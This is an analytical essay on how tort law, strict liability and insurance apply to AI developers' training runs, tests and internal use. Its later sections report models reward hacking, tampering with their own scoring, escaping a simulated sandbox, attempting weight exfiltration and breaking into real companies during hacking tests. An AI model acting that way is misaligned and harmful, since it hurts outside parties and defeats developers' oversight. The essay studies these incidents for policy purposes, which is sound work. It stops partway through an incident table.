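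Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes to fill it by widening the developer's duty to cover conduct by an AI agent that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Until courts accept a duty like this, negligence law protects people much better against an unreleased model that causes a death than against one that empties bank accounts. This limit is serious because an agent with internet access can probably cause financial loss more easily than bodily harm.

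A defendant may owe no duty of care even when physical harm is foreseeable. Courts can exempt a whole category of defendants because liability would do too much harm to the community. California's Supreme Court did so in 2023, when it held that employers owed no duty to prevent their workers from catching Covid-19 and infecting people at home. An AI developer could argue that lawsuits over internal research would also do more harm than good. That argument would be weaker if a few inexpensive precautions could have prevented a catastrophe.

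### Can it be negligent to build the model at all?

Every claim so far depends on the developer having done something badly. The case is harder when the developer took every known precaution and the model still did something terrible that nobody could have predicted.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks negligence law is inadequate here. Ramakrishnan reports his view that courts in negligence cases look for a missing precaution, so they cannot fault a defendant for choosing to undertake a dangerous activity if it then acts carefully. Some failures of advanced models come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, Weil writes, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". He therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

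Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk, but if he drives well, hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. If he were strictly liable for accidents, he would weigh his enjoyment of the view against the extra danger.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a model. Even with every known precaution, the project would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm to outsiders, an expected harm of $100 million. The company expects to gain $60 million from the project. If the company were strictly liable and could pay the damages, it would expect to lose $40 million and would cancel. Under a negligence rule, if Weil is right, it would go ahead, because no court could identify a precaution it had failed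 to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find the decision to go ahead careless in itself. Lawyers can describe the same choice as too much AI development or as too little care in developing AI, and he finds the second, if anything, more natural. Even under the first, he argues, judges have accepted that some activities are too dangerous to carry on. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

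He thinks the scenic driver escapes liability because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but no similar custom excuses a company that releases a dangerous AI system. Juries are also told in broad terms to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, and their instructions don't mention the economists' distinction. If a developer told a jury that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, the jury might respond by awarding punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had used that defence. Developers that have been sued have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

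Ramakrishnan has the stronger legal argument, because nothing in the definition of negligence prevents a court from finding that a careful person would not have gone ahead. How often a court would do so before release is much less certain. *Lance* is about putting a drug on the market, and most of Ramakrishnan's discussion is about the choice to release a model. The cricket case is closer to a training run, because the danger came from the activity itself and nobody sold anything to the woman the ball hit. But she lost because the judges thought the risk was too small.

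A comment in the Restatement also suggests that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to manufacture a product, the court may consider competing social concerns and rule that there was no duty. A court could respond the same way to a claim that a company should never have trained a model. To decide such a claim, the judge or jury would have to weigh the project's risks against all its possible benefits, which is far harder than deciding whether someone should have locked a door. Courts may therefore be unwilling to impose liability, as Weil worries, even if he is wrong about whether they can.

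### What strict liability would add

American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities. The standard example is blasting with explosives. Under the current Restatement, the activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The rule applies even if nothing has been sold. If it covered dangerous training runs or internal deployments, an injured person would not have to identify a precaution the developer had missed, and the company in the example above would have to count the whole $100 million before going ahead.

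Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will apply it to AI. They have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. He also expects dangerous capabilities to become common as more developers acquire them. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that openly available Chinese models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

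Both objections are weaker before release. A developer that runs an autonomous model on its own computers is the one using the dangerous thing, so the cases about gun sellers don't help it much. Millions of people may soon use capable models, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced ones, so training them is hardly an activity in common usage.

His third objection applies equally before and after release. If the rule covered only abnormally dangerous capabilities, courts would have to decide which ones qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably does. It is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software qualifies, or the ability to find them in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each capability creates and what might justify it, which is what courts openly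 ask in negligence cases.

His main argument against strict liability is that it can stop worthwhile projects when the developer cannot charge for all of their benefits. Suppose the $60 million project would also bring other people $70 million in better medicine. Its total benefit of $130 million would then exceed the expected harm of $100 million, making it worthwhile for society. A strictly liable company would still cancel it, because the company would pay for all of the harm but receive less than half of the benefit. A court applying negligence could weigh the full benefit against the full harm.

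Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan thinks this would require implausibly precise subsidies. A chatbot company with a general grant would still have reason to make its chatbot refuse useful medical questions if every harmful answer could lead to a lawsuit. But Ramakrishnan's objection, too, is mostly about what companies offer the public. Making a developer strictly liable for what its own agents do to strangers would not directly discourage it from answering a customer's question about medicines. The objection still partly applies before release, because strict liability could discourage internal research with wider benefits, including safety research. Even so, the case for strict liability is stronger for internal use than for public chatbots, at least for harms that the developer could afford to pay for.

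### Treating the model as an employee

An employer must usually pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability already applies to an AI company's human staff. If an engineer carelessly connects a dangerous agent to the internet, the company is liable for the engineer's negligence.

Some scholars would treat AI systems the same way. This seems to suit internal deployment, where a model writes code or runs experiments for the company much as an employee would. It would also help the stranger who lost his savings, because a court could treat the sales agent's deception as fraud and make the company pay.

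Vicarious liability requires someone to have committed a tort, and a model has no legal duties to break. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could handle this problem where the behaviour looks deliberate. He is willing to say that an agent that hires a hitman in pursuit of its goals intended the result, whether or not the agent is conscious.

Negligence is harder to judge, because a court would need some idea of what a reasonable model does. It could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same model, its performance becomes the standard, so it can never fall below it. If a general-purpose agent running a house burns it down, there is no obvious group of people to compare the agent with. A court could compare it with other agents, but would have to decide whether they should have the same design, computing power or tasks.

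An employer is also not liable when an employee's conduct serves no purpose of the employer's. That exception could cover many of the cases that worry people most. Suppose a company tells an internal agent to tidy up some code, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer for reasons unrelated to the task. The further the agent strays from its instructions, the more easily the company can argue that the agent was no longer doing the company's work.

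Looking for fault in the model can also distract from fault in the developer. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. But if it relied on a faulty database that its developer had supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably. The developer would then escape vicarious liability, even though it made the mistake of supplying the database. He concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in using or releasing a model that might act this way.

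### What legislatures have changed or proposed

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its sales.

The rule does not create a new claim. The injured person must still prove negligence or some other tort, and the developer can still argue that its model did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it. If a company's internal agent attacks a stranger's computers, the company cannot avoid liability just by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that it took every reasonable step to prevent the attack.

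Other proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for oversight. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments license private bodies to certify AI companies that meet a heightened standard of care. Companies that chose to join would be protected from tort suits over their users' misuse of their models.

That protection would not extend to harm from a developer's own use of a model, since no user has misused anything. A company whose in-house sales agent provoked an attack would face the same negligence claim as before. It is less clear whether the protection would apply after a model is stolen, because a court would have to decide whether a thief counts as a user.

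Ball wants oversight to cover whole companies, including their internal processes and the models they build only for themselves. A certifier could therefore examine conduct before release, but the reward for joining is protection from lawsuits that mostly arise afterwards. A company that planned to keep its best model to itself would have much less to gain from joining than one with millions of customers.

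The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, goes further than American products liability by covering products that companies put into service as well as those they place on the market. It applies when either happens after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A company puts a product into service when it first uses it in the Union for commercial purposes without having placed it on the market before, and a manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for their own use. On a plain reading, a developer could therefore be liable for a defective model that it used only in-house, and the injured person would not have to prove negligence.

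No court has yet applied these provisions, and their coverage is limited. They probably would not cover a training run on its own, because nobody has yet used the model, or internal use entirely in California. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so a business would need another kind of claim if an agent damaged its servers. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so claims that depend on a developer's carelessness still fall mostly under national law.

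## Why a valid legal claim may still fail to deter

A developer that carelessly lets an unreleased model injure a stranger may owe damages. But a company deciding how careful to be will also consider how likely it is to pay. The stranger has to find out who caused the injury, prove it in court and collect the money, and the first two steps are especially hard when the company has never released the model.

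### No injury, no damages

Nobody can claim damages for a risk that never caused harm. If a developer trains a powerful model on poorly secured computers and, by luck, nobody steals it, the developer owes no damages, however reckless it was.

This does not necessarily prevent deterrence. A driver who has never crashed still slows down in the rain, partly because he knows the consequences of a crash. Similarly, a developer that expects to pay for any harm from its training runs has a reason to take precautions during them, even if the lawsuit would come years later.

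Delay weakens the incentive to take precautions, because the managers who skipped them may have left with their bonuses by the time anyone sues. Since disasters are rare, courts also have few chances to explain what reasonable care requires. The suits against AI developers that Ramakrishnan discusses mostly concern what released chatbots said to their users, so a company lawyer who wants better security during training has few rulings to show management.

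### Finding out whom to sue

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that when a business suffers a cyberattack, it and its insurer may never learn whether the attacker used AI to find the software flaw and write the malicious code.

The use of a stolen model is even harder to trace. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can record what each customer does with it, but it has no record of what a thief does with a stolen copy. Ramakrishnan argues that a similar problem arises when a developer posts a model's weights online. Victims will often struggle to show which model a criminal used, so the need to prove causation gives developers a perverse reason to prefer this riskier kind of release.

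If a developer's own agent does the damage, the developer may have complete records that the victim doesn't know to ask for. A hospital that finds an intruder on its network, for example, may have no idea that an AI company is involved. By contrast, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, knew that OpenAI had made the chatbot that his estate's lawsuit says encouraged him.

### Getting the evidence and explaining it

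Once a lawsuit is under way, American courts generally let the plaintiff demand relevant documents from the defendant. Plaintiffs have good reason to look for evidence of bad behaviour, since it can increase the damages. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

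Such allegations can hurt a company before any verdict. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies are deterred more by the damage litigation does to their reputation than by the money they pay. A lawsuit over an unreleased model could therefore give customers and investors information they lacked and restore some of the market pressure that secrecy removes.

The plaintiff still needs someone to explain the documents to a jury. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of these companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations. He thinks many of these people probably still own shares in their old employers and have friends there. The testers also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, so they have a strong reason not to testify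 against those companies. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

His proposed rule would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's egregious behaviour, which would make experts less necessary. It would help most when everyone can see what the model did, but would do little for a victim who suspects that a developer mishandled its training data and cannot point to anything the model did wrong.

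### Proving that the carelessness mattered

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the developer was careless and its model caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a week of testing and an agent it uses internally then damages a hospital's computers. The hospital must show that the missing week of testing would have prevented the damage, perhaps by exposing a fault that the developer would have fixed.

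Weil argues that a hospital harmed by a model will often find it difficult to prove negligence, because nobody can trace the fault through the model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the model caused the damage.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn people about a danger, those who are injured can rarely prove that they would have followed a warning, so some courts presume that they would have. Courts also changed the rules substantially for people with cancers caused by asbestos. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), holding that a jury could conclude that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident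 then happened.

In another case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and his crewmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they last saw him. The captain decided not to search. The court allowed the claim even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor. By analogy, a developer that skipped an obvious test might be liable even if nobody can be sure what the test would have found.

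This is a good answer to Weil when the plaintiff already has strong evidence of carelessness, since judges tend to be more generous about causation in such cases. It's much weaker when that evidence is inside the company. It also doesn't help a victim who doesn't know which developer to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that mothers took during pregnancy and that harmed their daughters years later. They let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer recover from several manufacturers according to market share, but that method doesn't work for an unreleased model, which has no market share.

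### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Even a plaintiff who wins cannot collect more than the company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one would cost it nothing more.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. If it takes no precautions, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Spending $10 million on precautions would lower the chance to 1 percent, $50 million would lower it to 0.5 percent, and $200 million would lower it to 0.1 percent.

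He doesn't add up the costs, but they follow from his figures. Suppose the company is strictly liable and its victims always identify it and win in court. The company's expected cost is what it spends on precautions plus the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. To get society's expected cost, the chance of a catastrophe is multiplied by the full $200 billion instead.

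| Spending on precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company does best by spending $10 million on precautions, although $200 million would be best for society. Choosing the cheapest precautions saves the company $190 million and exposes other people to an extra $1.8 billion of expected harm.

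This calculation assumes that victims always win. We can extend it, though Ramakrishnan's article does not, by multiplying the company's liability by the chance that victims trace the harm to it and prove their case. If they always succeed, the $10 million precautions save the company $50 million in expected damages. If they succeed one time in five, the precautions save only $10 million. Below that rate, the precautions cost more than they save, and a company that cared only about money would not take them.

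Some real developers are much richer than the one in the example. On the same figures, a company with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the $200 million precautions if its victims always succeeded. Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it stood to lose all of that, it would choose the precautions as long as victims succeeded more than about 29 percent of the time. For the richest developers, the difficulty of tracing and proving harm may therefore matter more than the limit on their assets, at least when precautions are this cheap. Delaying a new model for six months could cost far more than $200 million, and even a rich company might then prefer to take the risk.

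### How far negligence solves the problem

Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule reduces the judgment-proof problem, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, the developer might avoid bankruptcy by choosing the safer way, because that choice could persuade a jury that it acted reasonably.

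The same would be true of a choice between two ways of using a model in-house. A negligence rule also helps the company's lawyers argue for caution, because they can tell management that following good practice offers some protection against ruin. They could not make this argument under strict liability.

How much this helps depends on how much care the court demands. If the court in the $200 billion example accepts the $50 million precautions as reasonable, the company will take them, because the cheapest precautions plus the expected liability would cost $60 million.

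A court that weighed costs against harms would require the $200 million precautions, since the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the company would rather be negligent, at an expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million on precautions. Even taking no precautions would cost it only $100 million on average. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives this company a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive levels of precaution, but on his figures the incentive is too small to make the most expensive level worthwhile. He accepts in his conclusion that insolvency remains a severe problem under negligence, though probably less severe than under strict liability.

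### Taking bigger risks to avoid bankruptcy

Liability can also make a company less careful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets learns that it has caused $8 billion of harm and expects to lose the lawsuit. If it carries on as normal, its shareholders will get nothing.

Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets and owes $8 billion to victims and other creditors. It can bet all its assets on a rushed project with a 30 percent chance of making $10 billion and a 70 percent chance of losing everything. On average the project loses $500 million. But if it succeeds, the company can pay the $8 billion and keep $7 billion. If it fails, the shareholders get nothing, just as they would have without the bet, and the victims and other creditors bear the loss.

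Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that an AI developer in trouble would race even faster towards extremely capable AI. That could harm outsiders far more than creditors are harmed when they lose some of the money they are owed. The developer could do this without releasing anything, by starting a hasty training run or giving its AI agents more freedom to do research.

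A government bailout might not remove a failing developer's temptation to act recklessly, because its executives could still lose their fortunes and reputations if the company failed. Negligence law may restrain them somewhat, because the company has a better chance of winning the original lawsuit and further recklessness could turn the jury against it. This problem arises only when a developer is close to ruin, so it is not an argument against liability for harms that a developer can comfortably pay for.

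### Reasons not to investigate

A developer that looks hard for dangers in its own model may find evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. A worrying test result can help show that the model caused an injury. It can also show that the company knew about the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from testing their models, following up alarming results or telling anyone about them.

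Makers of other dangerous products have the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because the companies have most of the expertise and information, and nobody yet understands some of the gravest risks well. Before an AI system is released, its developer may be the only one able to look for hazards.

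Strict liability would not remove a company's incentive to hide or avoid evidence. The company would no longer need to hide evidence of carelessness to avoid paying compensation, but evidence of bad behaviour could still lead to punitive damages. It would also have a stronger reason to avoid finding out that its model had caused harm, because a plaintiff might need to prove only causation.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability by showing that it took care. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that documenting good governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also describe a failure of governance in Japan, where the nuclear system before the 2011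 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while they went through the formal safety procedures.

Both accounts can be right, because the effect of a record depends on what the developer does next. If the developer finds a fault and fixes it, the record is good evidence of reasonable care. But if the fault can't be fixed, or would take six months to fix, the record is evidence against the developer unless it stops using the model. Liability therefore discourages developers from investigating most when they might find a fault they can't fix quickly.

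A developer also has selfish reasons to investigate, since a faulty model can spoil the developer's own research. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalise developers that fail to investigate, but he doubts that any change to liability law would be enough.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then have to pay for the risk while it still had the money.

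Ramakrishnan's figures can illustrate how this might work. His developer can pay only $5 billion of the $200 billion harm, which leaves $195 billion unpaid. If there were 50 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could award $3.9 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. The developer would then bear roughly the whole risk on average and would choose the $200 million precautions. If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $19.5 billion, which the developer could not pay.

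The proposal therefore depends on frequent warnings. In a later post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly when they are unlikely to produce such warnings. If a model behaved well until it had the chance to do something terrible, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. A developer could also train away the minor misbehaviour that serves as a warning without removing the underlying danger.

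Many of the most informative near misses before release would injure nobody. If an internal agent tries to copy its own weights out of the company and the security team stops it, the company learns something important, but no outsider has a claim. Punitive damages would give the company another reason to keep quiet about what happened.

American constitutional law is also an obstacle to large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $20 million of damage, a punitive award of $3.9 billion would be 195 times the compensation. Weil's idea suits AI accidents that are frequent, public and fairly serious, which are more likely after release than before it.

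### Making developers buy insurance

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses requiring developers to carry liability insurance for both training and deploying advanced AI, which would make them pay before anyone got hurt. In a talk that the Berkman Klein Center describes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed that the required coverage should rise with how dangerous the model's capabilities are.

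In principle, mandatory insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the developer in the example had to insure itself for the full $200 billion. An insurer that could see the developer's precautions would charge at least $2 billion if the developer took the cheapest ones, but might charge as little as $200 million if it took the most expensive. The developer would then spend another $190 million on safety to save $1.8 billion on insurance.

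Insurance can encourage a developer to take precautions only if the insurer can see those precautions and expects to pay claims. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the companies are liable for them. If victims could never prove who had harmed them, the insurer would have no claims to pay and little reason to care how the developer behaved.

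### The lesson of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a useful test of the idea, since it also covers technical risks that change quickly and are hard to observe. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces its growth to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people about thefts of their personal data. Customers sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The department hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

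The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, it did little to improve security. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also found it hard to tell which companies were secure. They mostly relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it required two-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that insisted on thorough inspections risked losing customers to less demanding rivals. Most therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies had little financial reason to improve their security.

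Insurers got little information even from the claims they handled. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom insurers hired to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case plaintiffs obtained the records. Insurance thus helped companies reduce their liability without making them much safer.

Other writers think insurance has done more to reduce risk. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that cyber insurance has encouraged companies to strengthen their defences, because insurers charge those with weak security more or refuse to cover them. They also describe owners of commercial buildings who fitted new roofs to reduce their premiums. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to normalise multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of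 identity. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, hope insurance can do for AI what it did for fire safety in Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that sells AI insurance, and Trout advises it, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

The successes involve precautions that insurers understand and can easily ask about. A new roof is visible from the street, and fires are common enough that insurers know what prevents them. An insurer could similarly ask a developer how many employees can copy its weights. But judging whether a model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored would be much harder, since the developer's own scientists may not know. Schwarcz and Wolff add that there is little agreement on how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so insurers might demand the wrong precautions.

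### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Before 2026, ordinary business policies often did not mention AI, and a company's existing insurance might have covered an accident. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers have been adding explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. That would include an internal coding agent even if no customer ever used it.

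By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In *The AI Coverage Gap*, the law firm Lathrop GPM warns that some insurers go further and refuse cover whenever AI use or development is involved. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages.

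Most of these exclusions apply to standard business policies, so they don't prove that nobody will insure a frontier developer. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. The head of cyber risk at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, so most of the money available to victims would have come from OpenAI rather than its insurers.

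A developer with enough money to pay a $500 million claim has more reason to prevent the accident if it is uninsured than if an insurer would pay. Anthropic, for example, was reportedly using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Econofact. The lack of insurance matters most for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, because victims would go unpaid and no insurer would have pressed the developer to be careful beforehand.

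A government that required full insurance might therefore find that developers couldn't buy it. It could ban them from training until they did, or require only as much insurance as the market would sell. The United States took roughly the second approach with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but an accident can do more damage than the cap covers.

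OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks. A captive could help it pay victims, but no independent insurer would check how it trained its models or used them in-house.

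## Risks from training runs, tests and internal use

Weak incentives before release matter mainly if something serious can go wrong at that stage. METR and Apollo Research argued in 2025 that a great deal could, but they relied mainly on scenarios. Since July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each confirmed that models under test broke into other companies' systems. These incidents show that a model can harm third parties before its release, but they all happened during one kind of test. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal research carry different risks, and there is much less evidence for some of them.

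### Pretraining

During pretraining, a model only predicts text. It has no tools and nobody gives it tasks, so it can't break into a hospital's network or deceive anyone.

The main hazard of a training run is the model it produces. If the model has learned enough biology to help someone make a weapon, anyone who controls the file storing it on the company's computers can use that ability or train the model further. METR compares developing such a model to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the results.

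The comparison is imperfect because a virologist usually knows which virus they are working with, whereas a developer learns much of what a new model can do only by testing it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid developing models that their precautions could not handle.

A training run itself injures nobody. Any harm would come later, when a thief, a malicious employee or the developer used the model, and the victims could be almost anyone. Until then, outsiders have no injury to notice, and the developer's own staff may not know what the model can do. METR adds that secrecy leaves the public unprepared. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce extremely realistic pictures. People who don't know that such a model exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of what they see.

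A dangerous ability does the developer no harm by itself and may even make it money. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help customers repair them, although the same skill helps criminals. The developer would lose a valuable asset if somebody stole the weights, so it has some reason to guard them but much less reason to leave the ability out. So for pretraining, the critics' premise depends on projected harm.

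### How reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, the model works on large numbers of practice tasks, called environments. The developer builds each one with tools for the model to use and a program that scores the result.

The score only approximates what the developer wants. In a coding environment, the scoring program might award a point when the model's code passes a set of checks. The model can earn the point by writing good code or by finding a way to make bad code pass. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

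Suppose honest attempts at a hard task earn the point 10 percent of the time and cheating earns it 90 percent of the time. If the model cheats in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its average score is

0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.9 × *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

Because the average score rises with the cheating rate *p*, training software that raises the score will tend to raise *p* too. A model that cheats once in a hundred attempts scores about 0.11, and one that always cheats scores 0.9, so on the developer's charts the increase will look like a large improvement in the model's work. If the task is broken and can't be completed honestly, all of the model's points come from cheating.

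The habit can also spread to other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview. The instructions in some environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" also in tasks that had never mentioned one. It also piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

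This harmed no one outside Anthropic, and no one outside could have noticed it. Anthropic caught the problem because it was looking, but by spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained the model on its own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide how it reaches its answers. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in training.

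To find out what a model would learn without these checks, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that its reviewers considered exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations where another AI played every computer system. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a scoring program.

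When Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this extra training, and on several of its public models, none behaved as badly. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, because the extra training is the difference between the two versions. It doesn't show how often ordinary training does so, since an ordinary run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones.

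Anthropic suspected in August that leftover flaws of this kind had contributed to its test incidents, but its September follow-up gave the idea less support. Anthropic searched its training records for one of the faults behind the incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found examples, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding the fault.

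A developer has its own reasons to prevent reward hacking, because a model that fakes its results is a poor product and a poor research assistant. Anthropic gave up training time to address it, although no customer or court had asked it to. The incentive is weaker when a behavior raises scores, pleases the model's users and harms only third parties.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had considered reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments of frontier models its highest-risk work, and had concentrated its monitoring there. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences around internal agents, but later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

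### Tests that broke into real companies

Developers test a model's hacking ability with an exercise called capture the flag. They invent a company, put a secret on one of its computers and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They switch off the safeguards that would stop a public model from hacking, to see what the model could do without them. The exercise is supposed to run on computers with no internet access.

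In 2026, several tests built by the security firm Irregular had a working internet connection by mistake. Models from three developers used it to break into real organisations. (OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in a separate incident.)

| Model under test | When | Whose systems it entered | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | Outside parties | Anthropic, September 2026 |
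| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 or later | One company, in four runs | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 |
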